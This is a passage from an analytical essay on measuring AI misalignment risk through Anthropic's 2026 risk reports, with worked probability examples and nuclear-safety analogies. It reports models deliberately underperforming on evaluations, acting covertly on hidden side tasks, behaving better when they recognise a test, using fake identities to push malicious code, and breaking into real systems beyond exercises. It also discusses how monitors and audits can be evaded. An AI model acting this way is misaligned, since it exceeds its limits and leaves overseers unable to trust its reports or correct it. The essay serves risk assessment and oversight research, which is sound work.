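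Repeating the test may not help. If the 30 misaligned models that hid their ability would do so every time, a second test would remove almost all of the 12 aligned models but none of the 30 misaligned ones. The joint probability would stay at about 4 per cent however many times the evaluators repeated the test.

Some kinds of misalignment would not lower a model's scores. The models in the 2026 break-ins ignored limits to finish their exercises, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to fool a benchmark's scorer. Faults like these are more likely to raise scores than lower them, so a test might detect dangerous capabilities in such models as reliably as in aligned ones. The models most likely to score low on purpose are those whose goals depend on what people do with the result.

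### Whether models really underperform on purpose

There is evidence that models can underperform on purpose. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 came across a developer's plan to remove its mathematical ability if it scored above 50 per cent on multiplication. It got 34 per cent of the answers right. When the plan was to remove the ability for a score below 50 per cent, it got 99 per cent right. An evaluator who saw only the first result would have badly underestimated the model's arithmetic.

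Apollo Research has found several later models underperforming in evaluations and behaving covertly in other ways. Its researchers never instruct the models to be covert, but they design situations in which covert behaviour would help with some goal. They sometimes supply that goal themselves, so the results are better evidence that models can underperform on purpose than of how often they would do so unprompted.

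In a more recent case, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra covertly underperformed on safety research tasks. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) cites this as one of several "sparks of scheming", which fall short of actual scheming, and argues that the models' motives in such cases often look well-meaning. But a low score is just as misleading as a measure of capability if the model thought it was doing good.

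### How Anthropic's August 2026 report divides the risk

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* is the fullest published assessment of real models in which this problem arises. It covers the period up to July 15, and its misalignment analysis mainly concerns Mythos 5 and the internal Model 2.

Anthropic defines the risk as the total catastrophic harm it expects from misaligned computations with safeguards in place. It first sets aside harm through routes other than its eight priority pathways, which it considers small because it thinks its list is good enough (Claim 7). It also sets aside harm from deliberately engineered misalignment, which it considers low (Claim 8).

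It divides the remainder into known misalignment, unknown misalignment that is severe and pervasive, and unknown misalignment that is severe but appears only in particular contexts. For each category, it multiplies the three factors mentioned earlier:

Risk = P(this misalignment occurs) × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic rates these factors in words instead of numbers.

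| Category | Probability | Expected harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because people have observed it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | Not rated | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Rated together with harm | Low, including probability (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

In the formula, the first factor does nothing to reduce the risk from known misalignment, because Anthropic accepts that its models are sometimes misaligned. The case for safety has to come from the other two factors. For pervasive misalignment, almost all the reassurance comes from the first factor.

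Capability affects the expected harm in the formula, but a model doesn't have to pass a capability threshold before it counts. Under Claim 4, for example, Anthropic reasons that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe by one of the eight pathways, and that current models aren't capable enough to do so. A slightly more capable model would have a slightly higher expected harm, whereas with a threshold it would count either fully or not at all.

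Claim 1, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, also concerns capability. Covert capabilities are abilities to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to evaluate its models and limit what they do.

### Why Claim 1 is not another factor

Most of the other claims depend on Claim 1, because Anthropic often argues that it would have seen signs of a problem if there were one:

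- **Claim 2:** The misalignment Anthropic has observed seems to come from models trying too hard to do their tasks, and it has seen no sign of covert misalignment.
- **Claim 3:** Earlier models showed no severe pervasive misalignment, and the company's tests would probably have revealed it in the new ones.
- **Claim 4:** Similar arguments apply to context-dependent misalignment, though Anthropic is less confident because rarer behaviour is easier to miss.
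- **Claim 5:** A model would probably need several attempts to cause a catastrophe, and Anthropic would detect at least one of them and respond.
- **Claim 6:** Even a pervasively misaligned model that had escaped notice would find it fairly hard to complete its plans.

The argument for Claim 5 shows how much can change if Claim 1 is false. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts and monitors have an independent 20 per cent chance of catching each one. They would have about a 99 per cent chance of catching at least one. If the model hid well enough to reduce the chance per attempt to 1 per cent, the chance of catching at least one would fall to about 18 per cent.

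Anthropic acknowledges in the report that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the probability that Claim 1 is false as a fourth factor and multiply the risk by it. Take unknown pervasive misalignment, with invented figures and the same expected harm in both cases:

| | If Claim 1 is true | If Claim 1 is false |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the misalignment | 1% | 10% |
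| Share of the harm not prevented | 30% | 80% |
| Product | 0.3% | 8% |

If Claim 1 has a 90 per cent chance of being true, the correct figure is an average of the two products, weighted by how likely each case is:

0.9 × 0.3% + 0.1 × 8% = 1.07%

Multiplying 0.3 per cent by the 10 per cent chance that Claim 1 is false would give 0.03 per cent, about 36 times too low. A subtler mistake is to average each factor separately and then multiply the averages. That gives 1.9 per cent × 35 per cent, or about 0.67 per cent, which is still too low because both factors get worse together. In the correct calculation, three-quarters of the risk comes from the one case in ten in which Claim 1 is false.

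Claim 1 is mainly about the dangerous capability part of the joint state, since several routes to catastrophe require a model to hide what it is doing. But Anthropic also relies on the claim when it infers from a lack of bad behaviour that its models are not severely misaligned. If the claim is wrong, the estimates of both M and C could be too low, and multiplying them would compound the error.

### The evidence for Claim 1

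Anthropic's evidence comes largely from tests, which show that its models do badly at reasoning without revealing it in their written thoughts, leaving incriminating things out of those thoughts, disguising their actions and misbehaving selectively. In SHADE-Arena, one set of these tests, the model gets an ordinary task and a harmful side task, with instructions to do both without looking suspicious. *Covert Capabilities*, a summary of such tests, reports a success rate of about 4 to 5 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview, compared with up to 3 per cent for Opus 4.6 and under 1 per cent for Sonnet 4.6.

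Those rates are low, although they were higher for more capable models. But the test works only if the model tries to do well, and a model that was good at deception and was trying to hide it would have a reason to fail. A low score is therefore weaker evidence about the models that Claim 1 is meant to rule out than about other models, as in the worked example.

Evidence about whether models can predict the gaps in Anthropic's monitoring has the same problem. A model with enough awareness of its situation could in principle predict them. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 and Model 2 to guess the most important weaknesses, neither named those gaps. They may not have known about them, but a model that intended to exploit a gap would also have kept quiet about it.

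Anthropic lists four limitations of its analysis. Models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and they might recognise tests more often. Their abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as they get larger. Some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects. The first two limitations directly affect whether Anthropic can trust its test results.

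Mowshowitz thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now but will become less so. He is more sceptical of the evidence for it, because a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise a test and behave accordingly. On Claim 3, Anthropic argues that test awareness only partly undermines its alignment assessments. Mowshowitz replies that it could undermine them quite a bit, and much more if the model is dangerously misaligned. As in the worked example, the error in these alignment tests may be modest on average across all models but large for dangerous ones.

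When Anthropic wrote the report, it had not yet examined transcripts from a hacking exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the internet. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published in October. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used false identities to press a real software developer into approving harmful code.

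The model deceived an outsider, which is easier than deceiving a company that records everything the model writes, so this is stronger evidence of a willingness to deceive than of the covert capabilities in Claim 1. XenoSpectrum also reports that newer models behaved better, and that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of being tested. If it came from awareness, the newer models might behave worse in real use than in the tests.

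### From "very low" to "low"

In its August 14 report, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose the higher rating because the recent hacking incidents had made it less certain. It also decided in retrospect that it should have rated the risk "low" in February. The change is therefore at least partly a correction, and doesn't show how much the risk grew between the two reports.

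Mowshowitz agrees that the risk was at least "low" and is inclined to call it "medium". He points out that nobody has strictly defined these labels, so the disagreement may be smaller than it looks. He also notes that Claim 8 rates the risk from engineered misalignment as "low", which is hard to reconcile with an overall rating of "very low". He became slightly less confident that the risk was low, because he had expected stronger arguments and assumed that Anthropic had used its best ones.

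He objects to Claim 6 because the factors are linked. If a model is pervasively misaligned and nobody knows, Anthropic's detection methods have already failed, so there is little reason to expect its safeguards to work. Anthropic claims only that they are "somewhat likely" to work, which he accepts is a modest claim. But the objection seems right, and it is a reason to estimate the unprevented share of harm for a world where detection has failed, which is probably much worse than the average world.

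Mowshowitz also doubts the argument that a model would get caught at least once, because Anthropic already tolerates some misbehaviour and the signs of a serious plan might look much like it. On sandbagging, he expects monitors to catch a model that consciously decides to hold back, at least over time, but not one that puts in less effort because it isn't motivated.

More bluntly, he asks whether Anthropic would notice at all. For months it failed to notice that models had broken into real companies, and it looked only after OpenAI's troubles prompted a review. Anthropic later searched its transcripts more widely, which offers some reassurance, though the company did not present the search as an answer to him. But that search began by looking for signs of internet access, so it could easily have missed a model that did poor safety research inside the company's own systems.

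Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's analysis for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk was low. Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions before publication. Reviewers working on these terms can check Anthropic's reasoning, but they can't find out whether the company overlooked something in its own records.

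METR had much more access in November, when it reviewed a different part of the report, on the danger of AI systems automating AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low. METR also thought the models might already have passed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for this danger. That month, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's newer models, that misalignment risk was still "low".

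### Evidence that depends less on the model's cooperation

Evidence from sources other than capability tests can make it harder for a misaligned model to hide its capability. In the worked example, suppose this evidence raised the detection rate for misaligned capable models from 50 to 80 per cent. A negative result would then cut the probability of the joint state from 6 to about 1.7 per cent, rather than to 4.0 per cent.

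Training provides some of this evidence. It rewards success, so it would tend to change a model that held back on everything. A model that held back only on tests of dangerous skills could avoid this, but its developer might notice that it had done better on similar tasks during training.

Developers can also train a model to misbehave and see whether their tests catch it, which is the most direct way to estimate how often those tests detect misaligned models. In an experiment Mowshowitz describes, Anthropic turned an early version of Opus 4.8 into a model that pursued high scores by any means. The modified model cheated significantly less when the task was presented as a test for cheating, while the original model's behaviour barely changed. When told that somebody would check for cheating, the modified model often tried to hide what it had done.

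Such experiments can't show that a test will catch misalignment that arises by accident. Anthropic argues that its deliberately misaligned models behaved badly in obvious ways, and that accidental misalignment on the same scale would be obvious too. It became less confident in this part of its argument after the Hugging Face attack.

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity, which may reveal something the model leaves out of its written reasoning. In an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found internal signs in 43 per cent of transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the LessWrong post that reports these figures, complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.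 Without that estimate, an analyst knows that many results are suspect but not which way to adjust them, or by how much.

A small outside experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line identifying it as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, cheated in 34 per cent of runs without the line and 7 per cent with it. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57 per cent without it and 53 per cent with it. peralice calls the findings very tentative, and they concern honesty, not ability. If they hold up, an evaluator who announced the test would have seen only about a fifth of Fable 5.2's cheating.

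Real use gives a model many more chances than tests do to reveal what it can do. A model that breaks into a company's network has shown that it can hack, even if it scored poorly on a hacking test. If a model has the goal of staying in use, deliberately underperforming at work would also undermine that goal. But everyday work may never require some dangerous skills, so their absence from the logs would be weak evidence that the model lacks them.

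In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, a METR post, Rein (2026) observes that models in recent incidents left plenty of evidence in their reasoning and in other records. In one OpenAI case, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, although the run continued for another two and a half hours. Rein warns that such records are useful only if the agent can't tamper with them, and wants companies to protect them as critical security systems. The records may also become less informative. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour were weakening.

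Weaker models are a useful comparison because they are less able to fake a result convincingly. If a new model beats its predecessor at almost everything but does worse on a test of one dangerous skill, the developer should find out why before treating the low score as reassuring. The cause may be innocent, such as a change in how the new model approaches the task.

Anthropic uses a similar comparison for alignment. It trained Mythos 5 and Model 2 in much the same way as its earlier models, which had shown no severe pervasive misalignment, and takes this as evidence that the new ones are unlikely to have it either. The inference is reasonable while models change gradually, but Mowshowitz expects tipping points, because a model clever enough to see that a plan would fail won't try it. It might start to misbehave only when it judged that it could succeed, possibly long after it had gained the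 ability. The good behaviour of earlier models would have given no warning of this.

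## Whether the definition holds as capabilities rise

The fuel in an ordinary reactor behaves much as it did in the 1980s, so core damage has kept roughly the same meaning. AI models gain abilities every few months, and the joint state of misalignment and dangerous capability could stop being useful in four ways:

- Every leading model crosses the capability threshold, so C is always true and the joint state is the same thing as misalignment.
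- Models go on getting more dangerous after they cross the threshold, so the conversion factor drifts.
- The threshold moves, because new defences, access and tools change how much ability a catastrophe requires.
- Models score so highly on the tests that nobody can say which side of the threshold they are on.

### When every leading model is above the threshold

If every model is dangerously capable, P(C) is 1 and P(M and C) equals P(M). This is only a limited problem for the definition, because C was there to exclude weak models and none remain. But P(C) no longer gives a useful upper bound on the estimate, so a developer can't lower the estimate by arguing that its models lack dangerous capabilities. The developer has to rely instead on evidence that its models are aligned and that its safeguards work.

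In October 2025, Anthropic finished a pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would commit sabotage (Anthropic, 2025). Two of its three main claims were about what the model couldn't do. The model was unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, and it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning even when told to. The third claim was that the model was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

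The scores mostly supported the claim about hiding. In SHADE-Arena, the test with a secret side task, Opus 4 never succeeded when the monitor could read its extended reasoning, because it kept mentioning the side task. With a hidden scratchpad, it succeeded 26 per cent of the time. Another test required it to plant a backdoor at least once, but never in an audited round. It always failed when the test ran for 500 rounds or more. But when the audited messages looked different from the rest, it succeeded 75 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for its predecessor.

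By February 2026 the emphasis had changed. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 made two claims about alignment: the company's training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals, and its assessment had found none. It also made two claims about inability, but these were narrower. Opus 4.6 could do many tasks that would take a specialist hours, but the report claimed it couldn't hide dangerous goals from the assessment, or reason and plan well enough in secret to get past the company's safeguards.

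In a broader risk report from the same month, covering all of its models, Anthropic accepted that some of them already met its threshold for high-stakes sabotage. It also set aside many older models as too weak to be of much concern even if they had dangerous goals. The same reasoning underlies the joint state, although Anthropic used it to decide which models to examine closely, not to count anything.

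In April, Anthropic gave up most of what was left of the inability argument. It thought Claude Mythos Preview might be able to perform every task on Anthropic's six routes to harm, given enough computing power, no monitoring and the chance to retry after failing. The only capability limits it still relied on were limits on how secretly and how reliably the model could act. Mythos Preview probably didn't meet Clymer and colleagues' standard for inability, which has to hold even without monitoring. However, the six routes lead only to conditions that make a later catastrophe more likely.

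In each assessment, Anthropic rated how much reassurance it took from different kinds of evidence. The table shows the ratings for four of the routes.

| Route | Source of reassurance | October 2025 | February 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding back on safety research | Lack of inclination | Strong | Strong | Moderate |
| Poisoning future training data | Lack of inclination | Strong | Strong | Moderate |
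| Poisoning future training data | Monitoring and data review | Moderate | Moderate | Weak |
| Escaping to outside computers | Monitoring | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
| Escaping to outside computers | Limited capability | Moderate or strong | Weak | Not listed |
| Running unmonitored inside the company | Lack of inclination | Moderate | Moderate | Weak |
| Running unmonitored inside the company | Limited capability | Moderate or strong | Not listed | Not listed |

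Limited capability almost disappears from the list, as expected when models approach or pass a threshold. The other ratings fall too, even though Anthropic said in April that its monitoring and alignment testing had improved since Opus 4.6. This is probably because the models had improved faster than the safeguards. For two other routes, targeted sabotage of safety research and planting backdoors in code, the main ratings stayed at moderate throughout.

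In April, Anthropic still relied on the limits of Mythos Preview's abilities more than the table shows. It was moderately confident that its monitors would catch sabotage, largely because the model was still bad at acting covertly. If that changed, the ratings for monitoring would have to fall further.

### When tests can no longer place a model

Before a model is clearly above a capability threshold, it may be unclear whether the model has crossed it. This was the case for Opus 4.6 on AI research. It had saturated most of Anthropic's automated tests, meaning that its scores were so close to the maximum, or so far past the pass mark, that the tests no longer helped to rule out that it had crossed the threshold.

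One group of tests used scaled-down versions of projects that Anthropic's researchers had worked on. The tests' designer judged that a score below 0.6 would show that a model lacked the ability of an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, so the tests could no longer rule out that ability, though they didn't prove the model had it.

Anthropic resorted to a survey of 16 technical staff. None thought Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and supporting software. Their reasons included that the model couldn't manage a week of ambiguous work by itself and had a poor sense of the company's priorities. But the question was whether such a replacement was more than 50 per cent likely. Someone who put the chance at 40 per cent would have answered no, so a unanimous no is compatible with a fairly high P(C). Staff estimates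 of the productivity gain from the model also varied widely, from 30 to 700 per cent.

Anthropic called this a "gray zone" and said that the model's margin to the threshold was unclear. An analyst can record a probability for such a model instead of a yes or no. Ten misaligned models that each have a 40 per cent chance of being above the threshold would add four to the expected number of joint states. But the 40 per cent is an opinion, and the next group of staff might give a different figure.

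A test's conditions can also change while its name stays the same. Opus 4 scored 0 per cent on SHADE-Arena in the October report, with its reasoning monitored, and Opus 4.6 scored 18 per cent in February. In April, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had raised the success rate from about 0 to about 3.8 per cent, but that figure covers only runs with long written reasoning, so it isn't comparable with the 18 per cent. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview somewhat better at covert action than the models before it, yet plotting the three scores on one graph would suggest that this ability had peaked in February.

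Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.6 on two other tests, one of keeping a password secret over a long conversation and one of taking an action at a chosen low rate. Anthropic found this surprising. It couldn't rule out deliberate underperformance, though it thought a model of this ability was unlikely to calibrate its underperformance so well without leaving some sign in its reasoning. Anthropic had seen one small example of the behaviour, on a test of AI research ability. Mythos Preview had several unfairly good answers to choose from and submitted a worse one to look less suspicious.

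In an outside review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, although it considered several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis. Its confidence was based partly on the model having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but this kind of evidence is available only after a model is released, and it can't distinguish an aligned model from one that is incapable or is waiting for a better opportunity.

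By August, even Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists. The company was also tracking the speed of its own research. It believed AI had made this research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Speed has no maximum, so it can't saturate as a test does. But it also depends on staff and computing power, and it shows an ability only once people are already using it.

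### When danger keeps growing above the threshold

A threshold treats every model above it alike, so a count can improve while the risk gets worse. Suppose a company makes 100 deployments a year, all above the capability threshold. Better training halves the number of misaligned deployments each year. But each year's models are also more able, and a misaligned one is four times as likely to cause a catastrophe as one from the year before. With invented figures:

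| Year | Misaligned deployments | Chance that each causes a catastrophe | Expected catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.1% | 0.02 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.4% | 0.04 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.6% | 0.08 |

The number of joint states falls by three-quarters while the risk quadruples. An analyst who still used the conversion factor from year 1 would multiply 5 by 0.1 per cent and get 0.005, which is 16 times too low. To keep the risk constant, the company would have to cut the number of misaligned deployments to a quarter of the previous year's number each year, not just halve it.

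Anthropic described Mythos Preview as the best-aligned model it had released on almost every measure, but thought it probably also carried the greatest alignment-related risk. The company compared it to a skilled mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless beginner does because people hire skilled guides for harder climbs. Anthropic concluded that it must improve its safeguards faster as capabilities rise, since keeping them at the same standard would let the risk grow.

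The mountain guide comparison is useful because it captures two sources of drift. One is the model's greater skill. The other is that Anthropic's staff trusted Mythos Preview more than its predecessors, so they gave it more access and checked on it less often. Better alignment can therefore make the remaining failures more dangerous.

A conversion factor can also fall over time, as the one for prompt deaths from reactor releases did. An AI developer could lower its own factor by improving its monitoring enough, and a count of joint states would not show that change either.

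### When the threshold itself moves

Better tools can move a model past a threshold without any change to the model. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to make a piece of low-level code run faster, and the company treats a 300-fold speed-up as equal to 40 hours of expert work. Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speed-up with new supporting software. That was more than double its result in the standard set-up, which must therefore have been below about 214-fold, short of the 300-fold threshold.

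Access has a similar effect. Anthropic's sabotage threshold depends partly on how heavily people rely on a model, so a company could push a model over it just by giving the model more important work. In February, Anthropic listed circumstances that would call its conclusions into doubt, and several concerned how a model is used rather than what it can do. These included a major government relying heavily on an AI model for important decisions, a model working in a risky setting where fewer than 25 technical staff could see what it was doing, and a model doing nearly all the work of a critical safety function without expert review.

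Defences raise the threshold for dangerous capability, since a model needs more ability to get past them. Anthropic has used Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in the sealed environments where it runs its models. This should make escape harder, but only if Mythos Preview reports what it finds. If it withheld some of the weaknesses, the threshold would be lower than the company believed. In this case, the threshold for one model depends on whether another model, or an earlier copy of the same one, was aligned.

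The number of large early releases, one of the nuclear surrogates, has this weakness because a faster evacuation plan could reduce it without any change to the reactor. Core damage doesn't depend on what happens outside the plant, which may be one reason it has held up better as a surrogate.

### Thresholds rewritten as models approach them

Developers also change their thresholds on purpose. The first version of Anthropic's scaling policy set out capability levels and the precautions each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate precautions in place before reaching the next level. On 24 February 2026 it replaced the policy with a substantially different version 3.0. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that the change broke promises many people had relied on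 when making important decisions, and described flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle.

The timing of the new threshold gives critics a case. In early February, the practical test for automated AI research was whether Opus 4.6 could do the job of an entry-level researcher, and Anthropic found it hard to rule this out cleanly. The new threshold covered models that could "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 was nowhere near full automation and did not meet the new threshold. The change in threshold therefore moved the same model from a grey zone to comfortably below the line.

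Some evidence counts against the suspicion that Anthropic moved its capability threshold to avoid its own rules. It had already promised to write a sabotage report for every leading model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that its compliance would not depend on such difficult judgements. It also admitted that some of its models met the separate sabotage threshold, which a company trying to avoid its rules would be unlikely to do. And the old threshold may have been too low, because a model could replace entry-level researchers without coming close to upsetting the global balance of power. The available evidence doesn't settle why Anthropic moved it. The motive doesn't matter to an analyst counting models that are both misaligned and dangerously capable, because moving the threshold changes how many models exceed it even if the models stay the same.

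Anthropic logged further changes in April, including what it called minor updates to the text, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, in time for the August risk report. By then Anthropic had renamed its February threshold for "High-stakes sabotage opportunities" to "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", but it was still a condition about capability. Someone who read only the new name could mistake the threshold for the joint state of misalignment and dangerous capability.

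### Reactors that core damage does not fit

Nuclear regulators have had to decide what to do when the term "core damage" does not fit a reactor design. Some advanced reactors have no water over the core to lose, and some use fuel dissolved in molten salt, so the fuel is liquid during normal operation. An analyst could stretch the term to cover these reactors, but it would no longer mean what it means at an ordinary plant.

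The NRC faced this problem when it wrote Part 53, a set of licensing rules intended for reactors of any type. One proposal was a broader measure of risk from the whole plant, but the final rule lets applicants choose the metric, as K&L Gates explained.

The measure can then suit the reactor, but plants become harder to compare. Analysts can't add the frequency of core damage at one plant to the frequency of a different event at another. To compare them, analysts have to convert both into a common measure of harm, such as the risk of death per person in the 1986 health objectives, which means the same thing for any reactor.

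AI companies already choose their own thresholds, so they have flexibility similar to that of reactor owners, but they have no agreed unit of harm to convert those thresholds into. A molten-salt reactor stays the same type for its whole life, so its owner can use one measure for decades, but an AI company may replace its leading model several times a year. It can therefore lose the ability to compare its own results over time, as well as to compare them with a competitor's.

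### What the repairs would cost

The example of the company with 100 deployments a year shows how much the choice of repair matters. For the middle row of this table, the analyst adds a second threshold where a misaligned model would have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. For the last row, the analyst weights each misaligned deployment by its danger relative to one from year 1.

| What the analyst counts | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
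|---|---|---|---|
| Joint states at the original threshold, or misalignment alone | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Joint states at the added threshold | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Joint states weighted by danger | 20 | 40 | 80 |

**Several thresholds.** An analyst could keep the original threshold, add higher ones as models improve, and report a count for each band between them. The risk is then a sum over the bands:

Risk = Σ P(M and C in band i) × conversion factor for band i

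METR already distinguishes between starting a small rogue deployment and keeping one running against determined opposition, and these could serve as two capability levels. Dividing capability into bands this way keeps results largely comparable, provided that nobody redefines the old thresholds. However, evaluators have to keep running tests that their newest models pass easily, and each band contains fewer cases and needs its own conversion factor. The top band also has no upper limit, so its conversion factor will drift until somebody adds another threshold.

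Weighting each case by its danger on a continuous scale matches the real risk exactly in the table, but only because the example assumes that the analyst knows the right weights. In practice the weight is the conversion factor, so the analyst would have to estimate it precisely for every model, which the surrogate was meant to avoid.

Weighting models by how dangerous they are also magnifies errors. If danger quadruples with each year of progress, misjudging a model's ability by six months doubles or halves its weight. The same mistake would affect a simple count only if the model were close to the threshold. Analysts can still compare years if they keep the original test results and recalculate earlier figures whenever they revise the weights, but figures already published might then change.

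C could mean the ability to cause a catastrophe despite the safeguards in place. Anthropic asked in April whether Mythos Preview could act secretly and without repeated attempts, which is a similar test. This definition keeps C informative even when every model could cause a catastrophe on an unguarded server, and it suits a company deciding whether to deploy a model.

A definition that measures dangerous capability against current safeguards is a poor basis for comparing counts over time. If new safeguards held in year 2 but the next models got past them in year 3, the count would go from 20 in year 1 to 0 and then to 5, though the company had misaligned models throughout. Two companies with identical models would also report different counts if their safeguards differed.

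A model could even cross such a threshold suddenly, by reading leaked details of the gaps in its monitoring. Anthropic relied partly on Mythos Preview not knowing about these gaps, and it left the details out of the public version of its assessment to keep them out of later models' training data.

Analysts could fix the definition for a set period and then review it. Anthropic does something similar with whole reports, which it expects to publish every three to six months. Even that pace may be slow. Its pilot report used evidence up to 20 August 2025 and was final on 26 October. By then the company had released Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and it decided that the report did not straightforwardly cover either model.

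Each time the definition is revised, new counts stop being comparable with earlier ones. Statisticians have the same problem when they change the basket of goods in a price index, and they deal with it by calculating both versions for an overlapping period. Suppose that in the year of a review, 40 deployments count under the old definition and 25 under the new one. The analyst can then multiply later counts by 1.6 to convert them to the old definition. This becomes unreliable if the ratio changes, as it will if new models differ from old ones mainly at the top of the capability range.

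A fixed timetable would also partly address the complaint about moving thresholds, since a company could not choose to revise a definition just as a model approached it. It would help more if someone other than the company made the revisions. Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to be independent of the company's investors, has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and has had to approve the reviewers. Those powers do not extend to the wording of the thresholds.

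Once every leading model is above the capability threshold, the analyst could drop C and count misalignment alone. At the time of the change, the count among leading models would stay the same. But companies also deploy smaller and cheaper models, and those that C had excluded would enter the count in large numbers unless another rule kept them out. Any such rule would itself be a capability condition. Dropping C also wouldn't address drift.

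The whole estimate would then depend on detecting misalignment, which is hard in the most capable models. In an exercise described in the April assessment, Anthropic trained a model to put flaws into code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. The company's monitoring detected the harmful behaviour, but its alignment audit failed to find the problem, so an analyst who relied on the audit alone would have recorded the model as aligned.

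Keeping the old thresholds and adding new ones above them seems to be the repair that sacrifices the least. It preserves the earlier figures. It also shows when models move into a more dangerous band, which neither the original count nor a count of misalignment can do. But it requires tests that can still tell the strongest models apart, and Anthropic had run out of good tests for AI research by August.
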